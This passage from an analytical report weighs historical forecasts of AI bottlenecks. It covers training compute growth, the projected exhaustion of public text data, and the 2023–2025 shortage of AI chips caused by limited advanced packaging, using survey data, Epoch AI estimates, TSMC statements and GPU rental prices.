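- They had often revised projects, however. Some 76% had done so at least sometimes because they were short of computing, and lack of researchers was no more common a reason.

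A shortage of people seems to have stopped projects, while a shortage of computing power made researchers shrink them. Respondents viewed the whole field differently when Gelles and colleagues asked how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress and would drive it in the next decade.

| Factor | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More computing | 59% | 40% |
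| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

In the survey, 90% of respondents credited talent for their own success, but only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had driven the field. This may be partly because skill and headcount are different things, and partly because of vanity. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the survey, CSET warned that researchers might overrate their own contribution. Researchers have an interest in saying that researchers matter most, much as chip sellers have an interest in saying that chips do.

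### Universities, companies and heavy users

CSET expected a wide gap between universities and companies but found a narrow one. Academics reported spending much less on computing for their most demanding project, but using about the same number of GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). Spending is a poor guide because 82% of academics used machines their institution already owned, against 52% of people in industry, and some of them may have reported a cost of zero. GPU-hours are also flawed because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, and academics may well have had older chips.

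Academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it, but they were no more worried that a lack of it would limit their future contributions. Most academics did not consider computing power a major reason to leave for a company.

The exception was people who already used a lot of computing power. Those who reported more GPU-hours worried more about future access, changed their plans more often for lack of computing, and more often made computing their first budget priority. Academics who reported the most GPU-hours were the most worried group.

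Even these heavy users worked at a far smaller scale than the leading laboratories. The highest answer on the form was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", and so few people chose it that the researchers merged it with the next one down. CSET itself estimated that a successor to GPT-3 with 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, would need 7,600 GPUs running for a year. That is about 67 million GPU-hours, over 130 times the threshold for the top answer. The survey contains very little evidence about the few hundred people who were building the largest models.

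### What training compute did next

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, finds that the growth OpenAI reported in 2018 slowed around that same year. Training compute for the ten largest models at any time then grew about 4.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early researchers had used far less computing power than they could have, caught up quickly, and then needed dedicated clusters and better hardware to go further.

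OpenAI's estimate was probably also too high from the start. Its trend was steepest at AlphaGo Zero and a related program, which used most of their computing power to generate training data by simulating games. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its main estimate because including such systems makes earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. A broader study of 118 systems, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found a doubling time of 5.7 months.

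According to Epoch AI's latest figure, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year. So most of the growth came from spending, as in 2018, and the rest from chips that do more computation per dollar.

| Source | Period | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
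| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | about 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2-fold |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5-fold |

The difference between tenfold and fivefold growth a year compounds quickly. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. On the trend that Lohn and Musser extended, the largest run by then would have used about a thousand times as many. At MIT FutureTech's rates, Grok 4's computing would cost about half a billion dollars, far less than American GDP.

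Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the 2018 trend could not last. Their second conclusion was less accurate. Training compute has grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. Developers were able to increase scale and improve algorithms at the same time.

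In a side calculation, CSET estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 4×10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's estimate for the GPT-4 that OpenAI released 14 months later is 2×10²⁵. OpenAI kept the model's size secret, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the scaling formula predicted the next model better than the trend line did.

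The cost problem remains, but it is further off. MIT FutureTech calculates that if spending on training keeps growing at its recent rate, one run will cost more than world GDP by 2040. Spending will eventually have to slow to a rate that AI's returns can support. The 2026 forecast used the right kind of argument but assumed too high a growth rate.

### Why the two sides could both be right

The laboratories and the surveyed researchers were describing different work. Inventing a method can take very little computing. In an appendix to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimated that the paper that introduced the transformer used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of computing. GPT-3, which used that design, took about 40,000 times as much. The first figure leaves out failed experiments, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. A professor with three students and a few GPUs would often gain more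 from a fourth student than from more GPUs. OpenAI already had researchers and a design, and could improve its next model fairly predictably by buying more computing.

Language models were also a specialty within AI research. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (The Hill, 2023), Musser pointed out that they made up about 75% of the 25 most recent systems in the database behind most charts of rising compute, while far fewer than three-quarters of AI researchers worked on them. Musser was right about the field, so the survey is a good guide to what the average researcher needed, but not to what limited the models that came to dominate the industry.

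The survey may have undercounted researchers held back by a lack of computing power. Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that academics with little computing power had already moved to subfields and projects that needed little of it. One respondent wrote: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Santos and Hani list efforts to avoid a shortage among the signs that it is a binding constraint. A researcher who gave up large models in 2018 would have had no reason to complain about GPUs in 2022, so the survey would have counted them as unconstrained.

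Other surveys found that universities did have little computing power. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the natural language processing researchers surveyed had access to fewer than eight GPUs. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for renting more. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024.

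### The verdict on the three tests

Computing power was not scarce for the leading laboratories when OpenAI named it as a constraint. Amazon's rental prices for GPUs had stayed flat since at least 2017, according to Lohn and Musser, and a company with the money could usually get what it wanted. The limit on the largest runs was how much anyone would spend on them. Universities were short of computing power throughout the period. By 2021 consumer GPUs were selling for two or three times their list price, though much of that demand came from gamers and cryptocurrency miners. The severe shortage of AI chips came only in 2023.

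CSET correctly predicted that the trend would break by about 2024, largely because the trend had already broken. OpenAI hedged its forecast and gave no end date. The growth rate it had measured did not last, but training runs kept growing quickly for far longer than the "several more years" it had allowed for.

Growth in training compute slowed from about tenfold a year, by OpenAI's estimate, to four- or fivefold. Progress in language models did not visibly slow with it, as GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came out after the change. This gives little support to the view that computing power was the limiting factor, because progress should have slowed if it was. But fivefold growth a year is still very fast, so the slowdown was only a mild test of that view.

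## 2022–2026: running out of text to train on

In 2020 Kaplan's team at OpenAI advised laboratories to use extra computing power mostly to train larger models. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much training text. Developers largely followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and by early 2022 the largest models had between 280 billion and 530 billion, but developers still trained each on about 300 billion tokens. A token is a word or part of one, equal to about 0.8 English words on average. While models needed so little text, developers had little reason to worry about running out.

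In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which they trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. For each level of training compute, they looked for the mix of model size and text that gave the lowest loss. Three methods of analysis gave nearly the same answer, which was that as compute increases, the best model size and the best amount of text grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's team had concluded otherwise partly because they used a single training schedule for runs of every length, and partly because most of their models were much smaller.

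To test the rule, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, the laboratory's own 280-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens of text, more than four times as many. It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best AI system to reach 63.4% by June 2023. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that one of DeepMind's fitted formulas describes the results poorly, but the main finding has held up, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

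### How much text a larger run needs

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and DeepMind's results work out to about 20 tokens per parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

tokens ≈ 20 × parameters

Combining the two gives tokens ≈ √(20/6 × training compute), so the text required grows with the square root of the computing power.

Training Chinchilla took about 5.9×10²³ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens). With ten times as much computing power, model size and training text would each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so the best model would have about 220 billion parameters and need 4.4 trillion tokens.

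| Training run | Operations | Text needed at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 5.9×10²³ | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 5.9×10²⁴ | 4.4 trillion |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2×10²⁵ | 8 trillion |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 41 trillion |
| Largest run likely to be possible by 2030 | 2×10²⁹ | 820 trillion |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are calculated from the rule, assuming all their computing power went into pretraining. OpenAI and xAI have not published the real numbers.

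Developers can also use up text faster by training on more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a company with many users also pays for every answer, so it may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, which costs less to run. Epoch AI calls this overtraining. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter.

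### How a forecast of 2024 became a forecast of 2028

In November 2022, Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of when text would run out. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text. Extending the past trend, they estimated that high-quality text would run out around mid-2024 (90% interval 2023.5 to 2025.7). When they instead estimated future computing power and applied the Chinchilla rule, they got early 2024. They expected low-quality text to last at least into the 2030s.

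The researchers defined high-quality text as the kind developers then used, which they modeled as about half web pages and half selected material, such as books and scientific papers. They estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Their forecast of demand was accurate. In 2024, the open model DBRX reportedly used 12 trillion tokens and Llama 3 used 15 trillion. But these developers had not run out of text, because the researchers had underestimated the supply.

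Epoch AI explained in 2024 that two findings had changed that estimate. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked collections. Because the web is so much larger, this raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. Researchers had also found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which increased the effective supply another two- to fivefold.

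The 2024 update of *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, estimated that the part of the web that search engines cover holds about 510 trillion tokens, and that developers could use 10% to 40% of them without hurting model performance much.

| | 2022 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as usable | Web pages and curated text, about half each | Carefully filtered web text |
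| How often developers can use it | Once | Several times |
| Usable stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion (90% interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) |
| Middle estimate for running out | Mid-2024 | 2028 |
| Interval | 2023.5 to 2025.7 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

The estimated stock of usable text rose thirtyfold, but the forecast date for running out moved by only about four years. Datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate developers need 3.9 years to get through thirty times as much text. Nearly the whole revision therefore came from a change in what counted as usable. The fast growth in datasets also makes the 2024 forecast fairly robust. The stock of web text grows by perhaps 0% to 10% a year, so even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than three years. Overtraining would bring the date forward, to 2027 if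 developers overtrained their models by a factor of five and to 2025 at a factor of 100.

Running out would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep making models larger while holding the text constant. DeepMind's formula shows how far that would take them:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that no model can beat, and the other letters are constants. Making the model larger shrinks the middle term but not the last one, so the loss levels off, and a larger model can make up for a shortage of text only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens would still support about a hundredfold increase in useful computing power before the loss levelled off.

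Epoch AI's 2022 forecasters did not think their projected date for running out of text would matter very much. They warned that it unrealistically assumed no major gains in data efficiency. In a poll, the team put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was even less worried in 2023 and gave a 10% chance that insufficient data would stall scaling.

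### Sutskever's "peak data"

The most famous claim that data was a bottleneck came from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end". Computing power kept growing, he said, but "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel and said "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). The claim got attention partly because he had done so much to persuade laboratories to scale up.

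"Peak data" could mean that the stock of text has nearly stopped growing, which few people dispute, or that developers have used it up. By Epoch AI's count, they had not used it up. Even if Grok 4, which came out seven months later, had put all its computing power into pretraining, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, a seventh of the usable stock. Overtraining by a factor of ten, as Meta did with the larger Llama 3, would raise that to 130 trillion, still less than half. The claim is more plausible if only high-quality text counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that there are about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and that models already train on datasets close to that size. Epoch AI gave the same figure in 2022, so expert estimates of how much good text exists still differed by a factor of thirty.

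Sutskever thought existing data could still take AI further, according to a news report that Low (2024) reposted. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* lists what he expected next: AI agents that act on their own, synthetic data (text that AI systems write), and more computing power used when a model answers.

Other leaders of AI labs were more optimistic about the existing approach. A month before Sutskever's talk, after reports that AI companies were disappointed with their new models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall". At the time of the talk, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, was emphasizing that each improvement from larger models took exponentially more effort, as Kaplan's formula had implied since 2020. In November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3, he credited better pretraining for part of its large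 improvement over the previous model and wrote that he saw no walls ahead.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including the company's co-founder Shane Legg, accept that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that can improve them. But they argue that laboratories may be able to turn computing power into new data, so the shortage could prove "a friction but not a fundamental blocker". They say it might still slow progress in the coming years.

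In less than a year, the main limit Sutskever named changed from text to ideas. In a November 2025 interview, which Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he still called pretraining data "very clearly finite", but added that Gemini's developers seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and thought the field needed new ideas. By then he ran a company with less computing power than its rivals, so he had something to gain from that view. Two days after publication, The Decoder's article on the interview, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), was updated to report his clarification on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, though "something important" would still be missing. He remained interested in hardware,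 and in July 2026 his company gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

### Using text again, and making more of it

The simplest way around a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated passes could have the same effect as making the dataset 3 to 15 times larger. They capped the gain at five times because the highest gains require an inefficient number of passes. The experiment also found that repeating text or adding computer code could make up for losing up to 75% of the text.

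Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Villalobos and colleagues. AI systems write far more cheaply. OpenAI's models reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of about 36.5 trillion a year.

AI-written text is a risky substitute, though. A model reproduces common patterns better than rare ones and makes mistakes of its own. If developers train each new model on the previous one's output, rare material thins out, mistakes build up, and after several rounds the text becomes repetitive and unrealistic. Researchers call this model collapse. Mixing in human text helps, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, includes one estimate that training stays stable only if there is considerably less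 synthetic text than human text. The survey also reports that synthetic data works almost as well as human data for sorting news stories by topic but much worse for detecting humor or sarcasm.

The problem largely goes away when a computer can check the answer. A developer gives the model a mathematics or programming task, and the model writes out an attempt that may run to thousands of steps. A program grades the result, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used in the 2010s to train AlphaZero to play board games against itself. The model produces the training examples, and the grading program keeps mistakes from piling up. OpenAI trained its first reasoning models this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers training on millions of reasoning chains that their own models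 wrote.

Reinforcement learning replaces text with computing power. It can use a lot, because each attempt is long and teaches the model only a little. Sutskever told Patel that, judging from what people were posting online, laboratories were using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. If so, the shortage of text has added to the demand for chips.

### Progress continued without much new text

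Evidence since late 2024 suggests that the shortage of public text was real but did little to slow AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen more than twice as fast at the frontier as among models without reasoning training, which is about what one would expect if pretraining was slowing and reinforcement learning more than made up for it. This isn't proof, because laboratories now give nearly all their best models reasoning training, so the models without it are weaker efforts.

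The most impressive results of 2026 came in work that a computer can check, and downloading more web pages would not have been enough to produce them. Genewein and colleagues list several. In one, AI agents proved that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. In another, an AI search found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. An AI-assisted project also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

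Forethought, a research nonprofit, says AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is probably the fairest summary of the year, though nobody can measure how much the shortage of text slowed progress.

There is less evidence about pretraining itself, because the leading laboratories no longer publish the size of their datasets. Gemini 3 suggests that developers could still improve pretraining a year after Sutskever's talk. But Vinyals was describing his own company's product, and Sutskever was relying on posts like Vinyals's. Outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from more text, better text or better methods.

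### Where data still holds AI back

The shortage has moved from text in general to particular kinds of data. Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality (how well it shows a skill) and its coverage (whether it shows the skill at all). The web contains plenty of finished financial models, for example, but few records of an expert building one step by step. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build such models as training examples. Data-labeling companies have moved from crowds of ordinary workers to specialists with credentials, and start-ups turn real software into practice tasks for AI. These efforts suggest that such data is scarce. The industry has also partly returned to Ng's argument of 2016, since competitors cannot download these private examples.

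Laboratories would need far fewer of these examples if models could apply one learned skill to others, but they are still poor at this. Sutskever compares two programming students. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and wins competitions. The other practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to the better career. He argues that current models are like the first student, and he suspects that companies make this worse by designing practice tasks to resemble the tests they want to score well on. His explanation is speculative, but it fits the fact that models can beat most people in contests and still reintroduce a bug they have just fixed.

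Work without a clear right answer is harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives creative writing, strategic planning and coming up with scientific hypotheses as examples, and warns that using synthetic data for them risks model collapse. Researchers are trying to train separate models to judge such work. How far reinforcement learning can replace human data depends heavily on whether they succeed, because a model trained by a faulty judge will learn the judge's mistakes.

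Forethought adds a limit that would appear only as AI systems begin to make their own discoveries. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum posts and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invents a better design, no such material will exist, and the next model may understand the new design less well than the old one. Developers could have AI systems write the missing material, though this would take resources. Forethought concludes that such shortages will slow progress at certain points but will not stop it from accelerating.

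### The verdict on the three tests

Curated text was scarce when Sutskever named text as a constraint, and developers had already gone beyond it by 2024, but filtered web text was not scarce, as far as anyone can tell from published estimates. Filtered web text has no market price that could settle the matter. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that laboratories, which were spending far more on computing power than on data, should start spending more on data than on computing power if data became the bottleneck. Laboratories have kept adding computing power very quickly since then, and no published figures suggest that spending on data has caught up. Expert-made examples are scarce, but neither Sutskever nor the 2022 forecasters were talking about those.

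Epoch AI's 2022 date was wrong. The group abandoned it in the year when high-quality text was supposed to run out, and the end of its 90% interval has since passed without the text running out. The replacement forecast can't be judged yet, because its interval has only just begun and its middle estimate is two years away. Sutskever gave no date for the end of pretraining, and "as we know it" can be read in different ways. Laboratories still pretrain their models but no longer rely on pretraining for most of their gains, and he was right that they would turn to reasoning and agents. He also called synthetic data a big challenge, which looks right outside mathematics and programming.

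AI progress did not slow down, although gains from pretraining alone probably did. The evidence for the pretraining slowdown is indirect. Training compute kept growing at its earlier pace, partly because developers had found uses for it other than training on public text.

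## 2023–2025: the shortage of AI chips

While forecasters were estimating when text would run out, the companies running language models were short of chips. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Sam Altman met about 20 software developers privately in London. One of them, Raza Habib, the head of a start-up called Humanloop, published his notes as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). He wrote that a lack of GPUs was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans, and listed four products:

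- **A longer context window**, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once. Most GPT-4 customers could use 8,000 tokens, and few had received the 32,000 that OpenAI had announced in March. Long texts are costly because the model compares every token with every other, so four times the text takes about sixteen times as many comparisons.
- **Fine-tuning**, in which customers train a model further on their own examples. OpenAI was not yet using cheaper techniques that adjust only a small set of added numbers, so each customer's job took a lot of computing.
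- **Dedicated capacity**, a private copy of a model for customers who committed $100,000 in advance.
- **Image input**, which OpenAI had demonstrated in March but planned to offer widely only in 2024, when more GPUs came online.

The shortage also made OpenAI's existing service slow and unreliable, which was the developers' main complaint, so Altman had a reason to blame the chips. But his remarks were probably not meant as publicity, because he was speaking in private and Habib removed the notes at OpenAI's request, as Kahn reported in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (2023).

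In 2023 Elon Musk, who was starting xAI, said GPUs were "considerably harder to get than drugs". Pascal (2023) quoted him that August in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, a study of the market based largely on talks with cloud executives. The executives told Pascal that Microsoft and Google had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands, and that Amazon nearly had. A start-up that ordered 5,000 could expect 2,000 to 4,000 of them in four or five months and the rest after about six.

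### Why packaging was the limit

In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on TSMC's limited capacity for a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). "It is not the shortage of AI chips," he told Nikkei. He said TSMC was trying to meet about 80% of customers' needs and the shortage should ease in a year and a half, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*.

CoWoS is a form of advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. For an H100, the main steps are:

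1. TSMC prints many copies of the processor on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts them apart. Engineers call this the front end.
2. A memory company, mostly SK Hynix, stacks memory chips on top of one another to make high-bandwidth memory.
3. TSMC makes an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains tiny wires.
4. It places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on the interposer, whose wires carry data between them.
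5. It mounts the assembly on a substrate, a base that connects it to the rest of the server.

The processor has to keep reading a language model's parameters from memory, and with ordinary wiring it would spend much of its time waiting for data. The chip's speed therefore depends partly on its packaging, so manufacturers can't skip that step to make more chips.

TSMC had spare capacity to make processors because demand had weakened in nearly every market except AI. On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), C.C. Wei said the company had no problem supplying the front end. TSMC expected its revenue for the year to fall by about 10%. AI processors for servers brought in only about 6% of revenue, so even a large increase in orders would take up a small part of its production.

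TSMC had no half-empty packaging lines to turn over to AI chips, because demand for CoWoS had tripled in a year and few products outside AI used it. Other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, offered similar processes but were slow to expand. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, explains that spoiling an ordinary package loses one chip, while spoiling an advanced package can lose several processors and eight memory stacks, worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. Packaging companies earn too little on the work to make that risk attractive.

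GPUs require processors and packaging in fixed proportions. Packaging was the scarcer of the two, so making more processors would not have increased the supply of finished GPUs. Yet advanced packaging was a small part of TSMC's business, providing only a little over 8% of its revenue even in 2024, according to TechSoda.

Packaging may not have been the only limit. One researcher told Pascal that high-bandwidth memory, which is very hard to make, was the main limit on GPU supply, while a retired industry specialist said it was CoWoS packaging. Liu and Wei were better placed than either to know about packaging, but they were describing only TSMC's part of the supply chain.

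### How a shortage inflates its own measurement

Liu's figure of 80% was probably based on what customers had asked for, and customers ask for more than they need when they expect to get only part of their order. For example, if buyers need 100 chips and TSMC can supply only 80, they get 80% of their first order. Next time they order 125, expecting to get 80% of that, or 100. TSMC can still supply only 80, which is now 64% of the order, so they then order 156 and get 51%. Orders have risen by more than half, although buyers still need only 100 chips.

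If TSMC had raised its output to 100 by that third round, every buyer would have had enough, but TSMC would still have filled only 64% of its orders. Once buyers realized this and went back to ordering 100, orders would have dropped by 36%, which would have looked like a collapse in demand. So when a supplier is reported to be filling 80% of its orders, buyers may be ordering only what they need and getting a fifth less, or they may be ordering 125 to get 100 and have no shortfall.

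Buyers did behave somewhat like this in 2023. According to Pascal, some companies were ordering GPUs before they needed them because they feared they wouldn't get any later. A cloud executive described a cycle in which scarcity led to hoarding and hoarding made the scarcity worse. Pascal's own estimate of demand shows how easily such figures can be inflated. He estimated demand at about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion, but warned that he had counted some chips twice. The total includes 100,000 for Meta, though he also gave a figure of 25,000. It also includes about 112,000 for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers, and another 220,000 for the cloud companies that most of those developers rent from. With the lower figure for Meta and no double counting, the total would be about 245,000, a little more than half his estimate.

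In December 2020, when investors were already worried that TSMC's customers had ordered too much, Liu said that holding larger stocks had "become a new norm for supply chains", according to the Taipei Times (2020). By July 2023, TSMC was blaming part of its falling revenue on customers running down their stocks, though a weak world economy also contributed.

AI chip orders did not collapse in the same way. In January 2025 an analyst asked Wei about rumors that customers had cut their packaging orders, and he said this would not happen, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2024 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC's revenue from AI chips had more than tripled in 2024, and Wei expected it to double in 2025. Customers pay only for the chips they receive, so this growth is much better evidence of demand than the orders were, since those could include extra chips ordered to be safe. Inflated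 orders probably made the shortage look worse than it was, but they did not create it.

### Checking Liu's date

Eighteen months after Liu's September 2023 statement was March 2025. Wei had been more optimistic in July 2023, when he expected some relief "probably towards the end of next year" and said TSMC would double its CoWoS capacity in 2024.

Wei later moved the end of the shortage to 2025 or 2026. James's *TSMC CEO predicts chip shortages through 2025* presents this as a correction of Liu's forecast, but Wei was also correcting his own. In January 2025, two months before Liu's date, Wei said that packaging capacity was very tight and that TSMC "cannot even meet customers' need". In April, Chen and Li's *TSMC denies Intel tie-up, announces CoWoS capacity doubling for 2025 AI boom* reported that the company planned to double capacity again that year. By TSMC's own account, Liu's forecast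 was wrong.

TSMC's building program does not seem to have been the problem. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that the company had cut the time needed to build a packaging plant from between three and five years to less than two. What TSMC got wrong was demand. In July 2023 it expected revenue from AI processors to grow by almost 50% a year for five years and reach a little over a tenth of its total. That revenue instead more than tripled in 2024 alone, which would have taken nearly three years at the forecast rate, and made up close to 15% of the total by the end of it. (TSMC had changed its definition of AI chips slightly in between.)

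Liu had warned analysts in July 2023 that TSMC could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue or flatten out the following year. His September forecast depended on that demand, since he could know fairly well how much packaging capacity TSMC would have in 18 months but not how much its customers would want.

### Why GPU rents fell while packaging stayed short

Rental prices suggest that the shortage ended long before TSMC said it had. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes past hourly rental prices for the H100. The composite in the table below combines many kinds of rental and gives extra weight to the large cloud companies, which tend to charge more. The contract prices are the middle half of the range and appear to be for one-year contracts, because their midpoints match the one-year prices SemiAnalysis has published elsewhere.

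| Period | Composite price per hour | Contract price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |

The composite fell 57% over the two years, and the midpoint of the contract range fell 43%. Customers could rent H100s on demand throughout 2025, and contract prices began to rise again only at the end of that year.

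Wei's account and the rental price were compatible because they concerned different chips. TSMC was by then packaging mostly newer models, which customers would install months later. The rental price was for the H100, which Nvidia had launched in 2022 and cloud companies had been installing in large numbers ever since. H100s could become plentiful for renters while orders for new chips still exceeded what TSMC could package.

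An old chip also loses value when a better one arrives. A researcher told Pascal that the H100 was up to three times as efficient as its predecessor, the A100, and cost 1.5 to 2 times as much. At three times the work for twice the rent, each unit of work costs a third less, so owners of the old chip have to cut their price by a third to compete. The H100 faced the same pressure once Nvidia's next generation went on sale. Some of the fall in rents therefore reflects the chip's age, but it's impossible to tell from the data how much.

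In 2025 the shortage was over for small companies that rented GPUs, but not for Nvidia's largest customers. A company that rents 16 GPUs can usually manage with older ones. The biggest cloud companies and AI laboratories want the newest chips in very large clusters, and Nvidia and other chip designers order packaging from TSMC largely on their behalf.

Liu's forecast looks better when judged by rental prices. By the first quarter of 2025, when his 18 months ended, the composite price had fallen by 46%. Pascal, who had asked specifically about H100s, expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2023 and perhaps through some of 2024. Contract prices dropped by about a fifth between late 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, which fits his forecast quite well.

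### Training or serving?

The products Altman listed in London all involved running or adapting models that OpenAI had already trained. In another interview that month, he said that if he had to choose, he would rather have more computing power for inference than for training, though OpenAI was short of both, according to Pascal.

Most of the delays were short. OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all developers in July 2023. On November 6, it announced GPT-4 Turbo in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). The new model cost customers less and had a context window of 128,000 tokens, four times the size of the one OpenAI could not offer widely in May. Developers also got image input, ahead of the 2024 date. OpenAI had launched fine-tuning for the older GPT-3.5 a few months before, but fine-tuning for GPT-4 was still experimental, according to E2B (2023). The shortage seems to have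 delayed these products by about half a year. New GPUs helped, but the lower price of GPT-4 Turbo suggests that OpenAI had also found ways to do the same work with fewer chips.

There is little sign of a comparable delay in training. Altman told the developers that OpenAI would probably double or triple the size of its models each year, and that the faster growth of the past was unsustainable. If he meant the number of parameters, training compute would grow between fourfold and ninefold a year, provided the training text grew in step, as DeepMind's rule recommends. If he meant computing power, he was predicting that growth would slow more than it did. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4, released in March 2023. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, close to the rate before the shortage.

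This comparison covers only two models from different companies and could miss a lot. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, argued in 2023 that the GPU shortage was limiting both product launches and model training in ways outsiders couldn't see. Laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments, so a laboratory short of GPUs could keep its largest training run on schedule while testing fewer ideas, and no public data would show that.

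The leading laboratories were also the least likely to run short of chips. Nvidia decided how many each customer received and favored well-known AI companies. Most of Microsoft's H100s went to OpenAI, while Microsoft's own employees reportedly had to queue for GPUs. A start-up trying to train its first large model had a much harder time getting them, and some models that would have competed with GPT-4 may have come out late or not at all.

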